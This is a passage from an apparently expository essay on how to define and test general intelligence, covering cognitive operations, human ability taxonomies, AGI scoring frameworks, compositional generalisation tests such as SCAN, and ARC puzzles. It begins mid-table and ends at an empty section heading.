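| black triangle, white triangle | black triangle, white circle | ? |

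The answer is a black triangle and a white square. One way to reach it uses these operations:

| Operation | What it does here | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Describes each figure by its shape and colour | If colour is missing, cannot tell the answer from a white triangle with a black square |
| Finding correspondences | Decides which figures to follow along a row; matching by shape fails because the first cell has two circles and the next has one, so it matches by colour | Finds no pattern and guesses |
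| Comparing neighbours | Finds that the black figure stays the same and the white figure changes | Copies the neighbouring cell: black triangle, white circle |
| Inducing rules | Finds that the black shape is constant in a row, and that each row has one white circle, one white square and one white triangle | If the rule for white figures is missing, gets the black triangle right and guesses the white figure |
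| Generalising | Replaces "black circle" with "whatever black shape this row has" | Carries over the top row's shape: black circle, white square |
| Applying the rules | Works out that the last row still needs a white square | States both rules correctly but chooses a wrong cell |
| Managing goals | Throughout, keeps a record that the black figures are explained and the white ones are not | Stops too early and accepts any cell with a black triangle |

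A system without the rule for white figures and a system with poor goal management may both choose a black triangle with a white circle. To tell them apart, a tester can remove all the black figures. The system with poor goal management will then probably succeed, because it has only one rule to find, while the system without the rule will still fail. Carpenter and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity with BETTERAVEN. The problems it failed without the two-cell rule also required it to keep track of several rules, so the failures could not be attributed to abstraction alone.

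The correct answer does not prove that a system used these operations. The system could detect that a white square follows a white circle in the top row and repeat that sequence in the bottom row without forming the rule that each shape occurs once.

### Guilford's grid

A list of operations can easily look convincing with little evidence behind it. The psychologist J. P. Guilford crossed five mental operations (including memory and evaluation) with four kinds of content (including pictures and meanings) and six kinds of product (including relations and classes). He proposed a separate ability for each of the 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 combinations. Evaluating relations between pictures would be one ability, and remembering relations between meanings another.

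Guilford supported the grid with factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining the correlations among many test scores by a few underlying factors. Analysts have considerable freedom in placing the factors, and Guilford placed them to match his theory as closely as possible. Akarinohon's *J.P. Guilford*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry, describes a reanalysis in which randomly generated models had as much support as Guilford's. The fit therefore gave almost no reason to believe in those particular 120 abilities.

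Guilford's grid had some empirical support. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) compared it with a rival model on seven of his own data sets. Versions with independent factors did not fit the data, but when the factors could correlate, Guilford's model fitted better than its rival. His categories may partly capture how tests resemble one another, but this is weak evidence for 120 separate abilities, and even weaker evidence that each depends on its own operation. In 1993 John Carroll, who reanalysed many ability studies, called the model "a somewhat eccentric aberration".

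Guilford's grid classified abilities but did not specify a procedure for carrying them out, so a researcher could not run a cell as a program, damage it and see which problems it then failed. BETTERAVEN allows this kind of test, though only on a program.

### Adding operations to a language model

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, added operations to a system that mostly lacked them, rather than damaging a program. They trained two small language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started at similarly low levels, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

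Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in four behaviours in the models' written reasoning:

- **Verification** means checking a result, for example by noting that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high.
- **Backtracking** means abandoning an approach that is failing and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting** means choosing an intermediate result to aim for.
- **Backward chaining** means reasoning from the target back to the starting numbers, for example by looking for a number that divides 75 when the target is 75.

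Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours much more often than Llama did. This was only a correlation, since the two models also differ in many other ways. To test for a cause, Gandhi and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write solutions to 1,200 games using only the behaviours they specified. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of the solutions, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The primed Llama improved substantially and matched or exceeded Qwen.

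Several controls make it unlikely that anything other than the behaviours caused the improvement. Priming with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length as the real examples, left Llama at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help. Priming with solutions that used the right behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct solutions, so Llama had evidently learned the behaviours rather than the answers.

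Another experiment replaced the Countdown examples with 8.3 million tokens of more general mathematical text. Llama went on to match Qwen after training on text rich in the four behaviours, but gained little after training on the same amount of mathematics in the same format with few of those behaviours.

The evidence that some of these behaviours caused the improvement is therefore good, but not equally good for all four. Every successful set of Countdown examples included backtracking, so the experiment cannot show what effect the other three would have without it. When the examples contained all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining, perhaps because Countdown rewards trial and error. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks, such as programming or creative writing, to favour other behaviours.

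Behaviours measured in a model's text may not match the operations inside the model. Later in training, Qwen wrote fewer explicit checks and tried one combination after another until it reached the target, but some process still had to recognise the right answer.

Later work shows how much such measurements depend on exact specifications. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) counts finding an error as verification and the change of approach that follows as backtracking. It does not count going on to the next calculation as backtracking. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behaviour only once per response, while Gandhi and colleagues count every occurrence, so a response with ten checks would score one by the first method and ten by the second.

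*ReasoningFlow* (2026) calls it debatable whether language models' reasoning in text is meant to resemble human thinking. The priming experiment does not depend on this resemblance, because researchers only need to identify a behaviour, add it and compare the results.

### Can operations be part of the definition?

In his entry on general intelligence, Yudkowsky objects to defining it by how it works, because any such definition would depend on a theory. He starts from the range of human achievement, which people can observe without a theory. A definition that required certain operations would assume an explanation of that range before anyone had established it. For example, a definition that required backtracking would absurdly exclude a machine that could learn any human profession without ever backtracking.

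Yudkowsky is right about the definition, but operations can still be hypotheses about general intelligence. Defining flight as flapping would exclude aeroplanes, but one could reasonably propose that birds stay up because their wings produce lift, and then test the idea on a machine. Similarly, AGI can be defined by breadth and learning while researchers investigate which operations make them possible.

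The claim that general intelligence requires a particular operation is a hypothesis and could be false. If the operation matters for generality, systems that lack it should fail in the specified way on many different tasks, and adding it should improve performance on tasks other than those used to add it. Gandhi and colleagues have not yet shown this second effect, because they measured the improvement on Countdown even when they primed Llama with general mathematical text. Their result supports backtracking as a cause of learning in that one game, but not as a cause of general intelligence.

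Yudkowsky himself expects different domains to share underlying problems. He imagines an ancient Greek who sees nothing in common between captaining a ship and working as a smith. With some knowledge of the brain, the Greek might notice that both require people to control movements and correct errors as they go. Yudkowsky's objection therefore allows a search for common operations, as long as the results are not true by definition.

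He also warns against looking for the basis of general intelligence only in differences between people. Someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds fly at all, not why some pigeons fly better than others. Carpenter and colleagues similarly point out that intelligence tests can miss a necessary process if everyone has it. All their students broke the matrices into small comparisons, a habit that a machine might lack. Because the students shared this habit, it could not explain the differences in their scores, and the researchers found it by tracking eye movements instead.

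## Lists of human cognitive abilities

Researchers need a source of hypotheses about which operations make general intelligence possible. People are the only known example of general intelligence, so a common approach is to list what human minds can do and check which items a machine lacks. Most of these lists contain abilities rather than operations, so they don't describe how people do the things listed.

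One early list for AGI came from a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) names 14 areas of competence: perception, physical action, memory, learning, reasoning, planning, attention, motivation, emotion, communication, social interaction, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and quantitative skill. Each has several subareas. Learning, for instance, includes learning by imitation, from rewards, through dialogue and by experiment.

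The broad list was meant to make it easier to notice abilities that a set of tests leaves out, since a team that begins with a particular test environment tends to choose tasks that suit it. Adams and colleagues used IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an example. A system would not seem human-level to them if it could not create new concepts when a situation required it, even if it answered questions about familiar things far better than Watson.

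They left the areas unordered because some research groups begin with perception and movement and others with language and inference. They called the list intuitive because cognitive science could not supply a complete one. The list therefore sets no required level for any area and gives no evidence that any two areas are distinct.

### Abilities found by comparing people

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method used here to decide which abilities are distinct. It is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, the critic of Guilford's grid. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as induction and spatial scanning at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the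 theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition. Most major intelligence tests now follow it to some degree.

In a simplified example of such an analysis, 1,000 people take six tests, three about words and three about shapes. Any two word tests correlate at 0.6, as do any two shape tests, but a word test and a shape test correlate at only 0.3. A single ability cannot explain this pattern, but two abilities that correlate at 0.5 can, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An analyst might then attribute the 0.5 correlation to a more general ability that contributes to both.

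These factors describe how people differ, so they need not correspond to operations. For example, knowledge of history and knowledge of algebra can rise together because people with more schooling tend to know more of both, even if the two subjects share no operation. An essential operation may also produce no factor if everyone performs it equally well, as with the small comparisons that all the students made on Raven's test.

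A list can cover the range of human abilities even if its headings are not operations. A person who fails every test of visual processing clearly has a problem with vision or something close to it, so a tester knows where to look. This makes the list defensible as a description of human performance, but it does not justify treating a low score as evidence that one particular mechanism is missing.

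### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. They adapted ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, gave each a weight of 10%, and divided each into narrower abilities. They left out physical skills such as movement and touch.

The definition comes with descriptions of tasks, not a fixed set of questions. Testers can use whatever tests are best at the time, and two testers may reach different scores. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published the following scores for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and GPT-5, a model from 2025:

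| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
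| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. The zero means that the model did not retain new information from one session to the next. How much this matters depends on whether stored notes count as memory. In August 2026, the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models, so the 57% applies to a 2025 model and is not an estimate for Astra.

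AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a follow-up article, describes GPT-5, which scored 57%, as "roughly halfway to AGI". That description is accurate only if the remaining points are about as hard to earn as the earlier ones. The 30 points that separate the two models came from only seven of the ten abilities, with no improvement in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

The total also depends on how the list divides and weights human abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Calculus, for example, counts twice as much as planning. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are separate headings, although people learn all three largely at school. Combining them into one heading with the same weight as each of the other seven would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 47%.

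Adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit the whole. Taken literally, that comparison would mean scoring a system by its lowest ability. GPT-5 would then score 0%, and so would GPT-4, which has four zeros. This rule would expose a serious gap that GPT-5's total of 57% hides, but it would make two very different models look equal.

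The geometric mean is a possible compromise. It multiplies the ten scores, each expressed as a fraction of full marks, and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 still gets 0%, because one of the fractions is zero. But if its memory storage improved just enough for a tester to award it 2 of the 10 points, the sum would rise from 57% to 59%, while the geometric mean would jump from 0% to about 52%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also limits how far strong abilities can offset weak ones. It applies its method to the profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and to 17 benchmark results for models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The benchmark results show imbalances in the newer models, but they are not scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities.

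A sum is better for tracking progress because it rises when any ability improves. A required minimum in each ability is better for deciding whether a system is an AGI, because the definition requires an adult's versatility. If the pass mark is 100%, the two rules give the same result, because a system needs full marks in everything. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

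Most people would not get full marks either. One sample question is to find the value of *k* for which the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equals 1. The answer is 4, but many well-educated adults could not work it out. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not a typical graduate, so it is hard to tell how a score of 57% compares with an ordinary person's.

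### Profiles measured against people

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier frameworks, including *A Definition of AGI*, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their taxonomy, published in March 2026, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech, text and movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. It also lists two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which require a system to combine several of the basic ones.

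Four of the basic faculties bear most directly on learning and thinking:

- Learning includes forming concepts, associating things that occur together, and learning from rewards, from watching others and from practice. It also includes learning new languages.
- Reasoning includes deduction, induction, analogy, mathematical reasoning and abduction, which means finding the most likely explanation for a set of observations.
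- Metacognition includes knowing one's own limits, estimating how likely an answer is to be correct, noticing errors, and changing strategy as a result.
- Executive functions include keeping a goal in mind, planning, suppressing habitual responses, switching between tasks and resolving conflicts between goals. They also include working memory, which involves attention and sometimes reasoning as well as storage.

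Burnell and colleagues intend these entries to describe what a system can do, not how it does it. But they say in their entry on reasoning that "automatic pattern matching" would not normally count, which is a condition on how a system reaches its answer. A tester who sees only correct answers cannot tell whether the system meets this condition.

To build a profile, testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and a large sample of people. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. If the system outperformed 620 of 1,000 people on the learning tasks, it would be at the 62nd percentile for learning. Testers would repeat this for each faculty, using tasks that isolate it as far as possible and that the system has not seen before.

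Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the human median on any faculty as a sign of significant weakness. By that standard, most people have significant weaknesses. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so the real proportion is probably much higher, but it cannot be more than half. A system slightly below the median on one faculty might therefore be as general as a typical person, so how far it is from the median matters more than whether it is below it.

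The March 2026 paper contains profiles of three hypothetical systems but no real ones. To help fill the gaps in testing, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, offering $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Submissions closed on April 16, and results were due on June 1. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entrant's benchmark for the executive functions track. To produce profiles from such tests, researchers would still have to collect results from a suitable sample of people.

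### Human categories and machines

The lists differ in where they put some of the abilities most relevant to general intelligence:

| Ability | Adams and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | An area of its own | One point within on-the-spot reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Working memory | Part of memory | A broad ability of its own | Part of executive functions |
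| Understanding other minds | Part of modelling oneself and others | Two points within on-the-spot reasoning | Part of social cognition |
| Forming new concepts | Part of building and creation | No separate entry | Part of learning |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | Self-awareness, within modelling oneself and others | No separate entry | A faculty of its own |

All three groups drew on research about people, so the differences between their lists partly reflect convenience. Machines may not fit any of these categories well. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to AI, and they are certain that AI systems will develop capabilities that do not fit neatly into their taxonomy.

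People take in written text through sight or touch, whereas a language model receives it directly as tokens. Burnell and colleagues therefore gave text perception its own entry in their list, although people have no separate faculty for it. This difference also helps explain why a model may understand a long passage but have trouble with spelling, which would be odd in a human reader.

In the scores from October 2025, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned full marks for working memory in text, although GPT-5 was much better at managing long documents. Hendrycks and colleagues counted that improvement under reading comprehension instead. They also cite studies in which many AI capabilities rose with the computing power used in training. A factor analysis of AI models might therefore find a strong general factor that mostly reflects the size of the training run.

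The mismatch is a serious problem when a human list is used to diagnose a machine, but less serious when the list is used only to test for human breadth. A system that cannot remember yesterday's conversation lacks an ability that a human assistant has, however its designers organise its memory. The part that needs repair, though, may not correspond to any human faculty.

### Reasoning elements in written traces

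*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science. This more detailed list might come closer to identifying cognitive operations. Twelve of the elements are operations, such as verification, abstraction and breaking a problem into parts. Seven are ways of organising knowledge, for example by cause and effect or by position in space. Five are controls that select and monitor a line of reasoning, and four are properties of sound reasoning, such as logical coherence.

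The distinctions can be quite exact. For example, a child building a Lego spaceship uses verification to check that two pieces connect, and evaluation, one of the controls, to consider whether the spaceship as a whole is going well and whether to change her approach.

Kargupta and colleagues looked for these elements in reasoning traces, which are the steps a model writes out or a person says aloud while solving a problem. GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and rated it 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, used 54 human traces. A revised version has 1,346, along with about 192,000 traces from models and training data. For a direct comparison, people and 15 models worked on the same 30 problems.

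Every element in the human traces also appeared in the models' traces. After a correction for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more frequent in the models' traces, though this may be partly because people thinking aloud skip familiar steps. Two of the controls, awareness of context and self-awareness, were more frequent in the human traces.

On a simple checklist, the models would therefore appear to have the full human repertoire, but they differed from people in when they used it. On open-ended problems, people considered their goals and their own limits slightly more than they did on well-defined ones, while the models considered both less and checked their work much less. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learn to check their work mainly on problems with verifiable answers, because those are the problems where training rewards it.

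The ratings for logical coherence are a reason to be careful with the method itself. In people, correct traces averaged 1.81 and incorrect ones 1.02, a difference of 0.79. In models, the difference was only 0.18. Models can evidently write coherent text even when their reasoning has gone wrong, so a coherent trace is weak evidence about the process that produced the answer.

Kargupta and colleagues also tried to improve the models' reasoning. They took sequences of elements from successful traces, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn them into instructions, and placed the instructions before each problem. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points across the 15 models, too little to rule out chance. It rose by 5.3 points in the five strongest models and fell by 3.6 in the five weakest.

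The strongest models improved most on dilemmas, by 18.8 points. Dilemmas have no agreed answer, so GPT-4.1 judged each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. The higher scores may therefore reflect better reasoning, or only answers more like Claude's. Gandhi and colleagues have much stronger evidence for a causal effect because, when they primed Llama to backtrack, they could check its answers by arithmetic.

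### Generality without a list

Testers can also measure generality without naming any abilities. They need a pool of tasks and a number for the difficulty of each one. They plot the system's success rate ψ(h) at every difficulty h, and then calculate:

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality = 1 ÷ S

Capability is the area under the curve. Spread is zero if the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. For a given capability, spread grows as the system fails more easy tasks and solves more hard ones.

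Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. System A solves every task below 5 and none above. Its capability is 5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. System B solves half of the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2. B might solve every problem about numbers and none about words. The measure detects this specialisation from B's failures on easy tasks, even if the tester doesn't know that numbers and words are separate categories.

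Results on letter series, in which the solver must find a missing letter, show the same effect. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions scored well on capability but lower on generality than most of the 48 people who took the test, because they solved some difficult arithmetic progressions and failed simple series of other kinds.

The measure still depends on the pool of tasks. A program that solved every letter series would get a perfect score for generality, even if it could do nothing else. To measure general intelligence, testers would need a much wider pool, and choosing it would involve many of the same decisions as making a list of abilities.

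They would also have to decide what makes a task difficult. When researchers applied the measure to 419 programs that classified a set of 150 flowers, a decision tree was the most general by one standard of difficulty and a support vector machine by another. The choice could matter even more in comparisons between people and machines. If difficulty is the proportion of people who fail, recalling yesterday's conversation is very easy and evaluating an unfamiliar integral is hard. GPT-5 would then seem very uneven. A standard based on the computation each task requires might give a different result.

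### Whether human abilities are general

Goldfeder and colleagues have a more basic objection to defining AGI by human abilities. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world. Computers mastered chess before walking, even though walking seems easier to us, which suggests that people judge difficulty by what they evolved to do. Some animals also do things that humans cannot do well, such as navigating by echolocation. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent, because it treats the human mind as general when it is not, and needlessly narrow, because machines could do useful things that no person can.

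The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". Adams and colleagues had already accepted that human intelligence is broadly capable but biased towards the environments it develops in. A definition can use human breadth as its standard without implying that people can learn everything. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the wording of a goal matters, because researchers who believe people are fully general may aim only to imitate them.

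The objection that these lists are too narrow is harder to answer. A list of human abilities omits useful skills that people lack, and it may include items that matter only because of how humans live and remember. These limits are acceptable when testing whether a machine has the breadth of human competence, but they are a bigger problem when identifying which operations any general intelligence must have. Humans are a single example, and some of their operations may solve problems that a machine does not face.

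## Inferring rules from few examples and recombining known parts

Every general learner, human or not, meets situations that nobody prepared it for, and two operations would help it handle them. Abstraction uses a few examples to infer a rule that also covers new cases. Without it, a system may find a rule that fits every example but fails on the next case. Recombination produces the right result for a new arrangement of known parts, such as words, rules or actions. Without it, a system may handle every part and many familiar arrangements correctly but fail on a new one.

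### The systematicity argument

The best-known argument about neural networks and recombination is much older than today's language models. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), aimed it at connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John.
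2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Reusable parts would explain it. If the thought is a structure made of *John*, *loves* and *the girl*, anyone who can build it already has what the reversed thought requires.
4. Unstructured wholes would not explain it. The two thoughts would then have no more to do with each other than understanding "rabbit" has to do with understanding "tree".
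5. Nothing about a connectionist network requires its representations to have reusable parts.
6. So the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the sense that a network is the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

A phrase book illustrates the fourth premise. A traveller can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals were systematic too. They were prepared to bet that few animals could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but not the picture with the triangle larger than the square.

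The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected to the third premise, as *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. A program can have separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, yet produce "John loves Mary" and never "Mary loves John". Reusable parts therefore don't guarantee systematic behaviour. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) answer cases like this by arguing that someone would have to add a special restriction to a symbolic system to create such a gap, whereas a network can have the gap without any special arrangement.

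The fifth premise does not rule out that training might give a network reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically, as it would if it implemented a system of symbols. They objected that connectionism did not explain why all minds behave systematically. Behaviour matters more than this explanation when testing an AI system, but an explanation would give testers a reason to expect the same behaviour on problems they have not tried.

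### An artificial language of commands

The argument rested on thought experiments until researchers built tests for it. *Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, built from 13 words. Each command has one correct translation into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where the two left turns make the agent face backwards.

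Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and dominated machine translation in those years. The results depended enormously on which commands they kept back for the test:

| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
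| "Turn left" on its own, and everything without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" on its own, and everything without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks in the last row had been trained on "run twice" and "walk twice" and had learned to translate "jump", but could not translate "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the translation of commands such as "walk left", so the networks had already seen it in many combinations. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks evidently generalised from similar cases and had no rule of the form "do *x* twice" that they could apply to a new *x*.

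One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter command "jump right and turn left". Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules either.

### Training a network to recombine

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 miniature languages instead of one. Each input contained some example phrases with their meanings and a new phrase to interpret. In one language, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" a blue circle, "dax fep" three red circles and "dax kiki lug" a blue circle followed by a red one. "Lug fep" therefore means three blue circles. Because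 the words changed meaning from one language to the next, memorising them did not help, and the network had to infer their meanings from the examples.

With its weights fixed, the network gave the correct answer 82.4% of the time on a new language, compared with 80.7% for the 25 people who took the same test. A related version of the training cut errors on SCAN's "jump" test to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for a transformer trained in the ordinary way. Both networks were of the same type, so the difference must have come from the training. However, the specially trained network got every answer wrong on the SCAN test with longer sequences.

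Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the work at most demonstrated systematic behaviour without explaining it, and that the behaviour is not very systematic. They tested the most systematic version of the network on 100 new phrases in the language from the human experiment, changing which words stood for which colours and functions. It was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25. On one phrase, it did much worse when the colour it had to use in a new way was yellow.

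The network's most revealing failure was with repetition. Its training languages included words for repeating something two to eight times, but it could not learn a word for repeating something nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new versions without fourfold repetition, those versions could not reliably learn a word for it. They did not test people on these problems, but it is hard to imagine someone who can repeat a colour three or five times on request but not four.

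The special training therefore seems to have given the network a real operation, which applies a known function to a newly learned word. But the operation works mainly on the kinds of function that the training covered, a limit Lake and Baroni acknowledge. The result shows that a standard network can recombine known parts, but not how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of rule.

### Recombination in larger models

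Large language models get no such special training, but they learn from an enormous variety of text. GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's 2023 task. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapted the task to shapes on a grid. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects move down a square and green objects flip over, so a green L should do both. The examples show such rules singly and in pairs, and the test question requires combining three. A network with 5.7 million weights, trained with Lake and Baroni's method, clearly outperformed o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though all three are now well behind the best current models.

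SCAN also leaves out much of what makes recombination hard. Each command already contains the actions and their order, so the system only translates a given plan. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces a puzzle in which the system has to find the plan. It sees two six-by-six boards of digits and must turn one into the other by shifting rows and columns or rotating small blocks, where one move often partly undoes another.

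Qi and colleagues' largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary new boards but only 55.3% of a set with more interaction between moves. Within that set, it solved 15.8% of the third with the longest solutions. When they limited the interactions, or supplied every move except the last, its success rate returned to about the ordinary level. These were small networks trained only on this puzzle, so the results are weak evidence about a system like Astra. But they show that a system can pass a SCAN-like test without being able to foresee how parts will interact or to choose the parts itself.

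Recent language models are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, according to *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026). Length is a persistent problem, since a model that can label one short passage correctly may go wrong when it has to label thousands and count the results. Zhang and colleagues put a model inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees. The full text stays outside the model, which writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, passes each piece to a fresh copy of a model and combines the answers. After training only on short tasks, the system handled versions 2 to 64 times as long, while the same model without the harness improved less.

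In this arrangement, no single call to the model is very unusual, even if the whole task is new. Ordinary code does part of the recombination, so a tester who wants to attribute success to the model itself needs to compare its performance with and without the harness.

### ARC puzzles

SCAN is a poor test of abstraction because it supplies thousands of examples of each rule, whereas Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, supply very few. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each puzzle contains a few demonstration pairs, usually about three, that show a grid of coloured cells before and after an unstated change. The solver has to find the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right, and may make two attempts. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours.

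The puzzles assume only core knowledge priors, the basic assumptions about the world that children typically have before age four. For example, objects persist and hold together, some things act towards goals, small collections can be counted, and shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another. No puzzle requires language or facts about the world, so neither people nor machines gain an advantage from having read more, which makes comparisons between them fairer.

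Chollet wanted to test the ability to acquire skill rather than skill itself, so each ARC puzzle has its own rule that nobody can prepare for. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, reviewers compared the puzzles and treated two as redundant if one program would probably solve both. Only the complete rules are unique. Parts such as reflecting, counting and recolouring recur from puzzle to puzzle, so solvers have to recombine them as well as find the rule.

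ARC-AGI-2 demands much more recombination than its predecessor. Its designers used four main devices:

- **Several rules at once.** A solver may have to cut out a framed area, resize some shapes and fit each one into a matching hole.
- **Steps that depend on earlier steps.** The position of each new object follows from where the previous one went.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The colour of an outline may determine whether shapes stack on the left or on the right.
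- **Symbols defined within the puzzle.** A rectangle with two holes may specify the colour for every shape with two holes.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Chollet and colleagues measured 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2 in their own sample. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle used for scoring was solved by at least two people without special training.

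### A one-row puzzle

The following puzzle has the same form as an ARC task, but each grid has only one row. R, B, Y and P are red, blue, yellow and purple cells, g is a grey cell, and a dot is an empty cell.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | `R . g g . g g g . .` | `R . g g . R R R . .` |
| Demonstration 2 | `B . g g g g . g . .` | `B . B B B B . g . .` |
| Demonstration 3 | `Y . g . g g . g . .` | `Y . g . Y Y . g . .` |
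| Test | `P . g g g . g g g g` | ? |

Several rules fit the first demonstration. One is "Turn the last grey block red", but the second demonstration rules it out because the first block turns blue. "Give every block of three or more cells the colour of the first cell" fits the first two demonstrations but not the third, where a block of two changes. "Give the longest grey block the colour of the first cell" fits all three, and the answer is `P . g g g . P P P P`.

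No demonstration contains purple, so a solver whose rule names red, blue and yellow can't answer, but one whose rule refers to "the colour of the first cell" can. Abstraction gives the rule a variable, and recombination fills it with a new value. The recurrent networks that could carry out "run twice" but not "jump twice" lacked a rule with such a variable.

### How the scores rose

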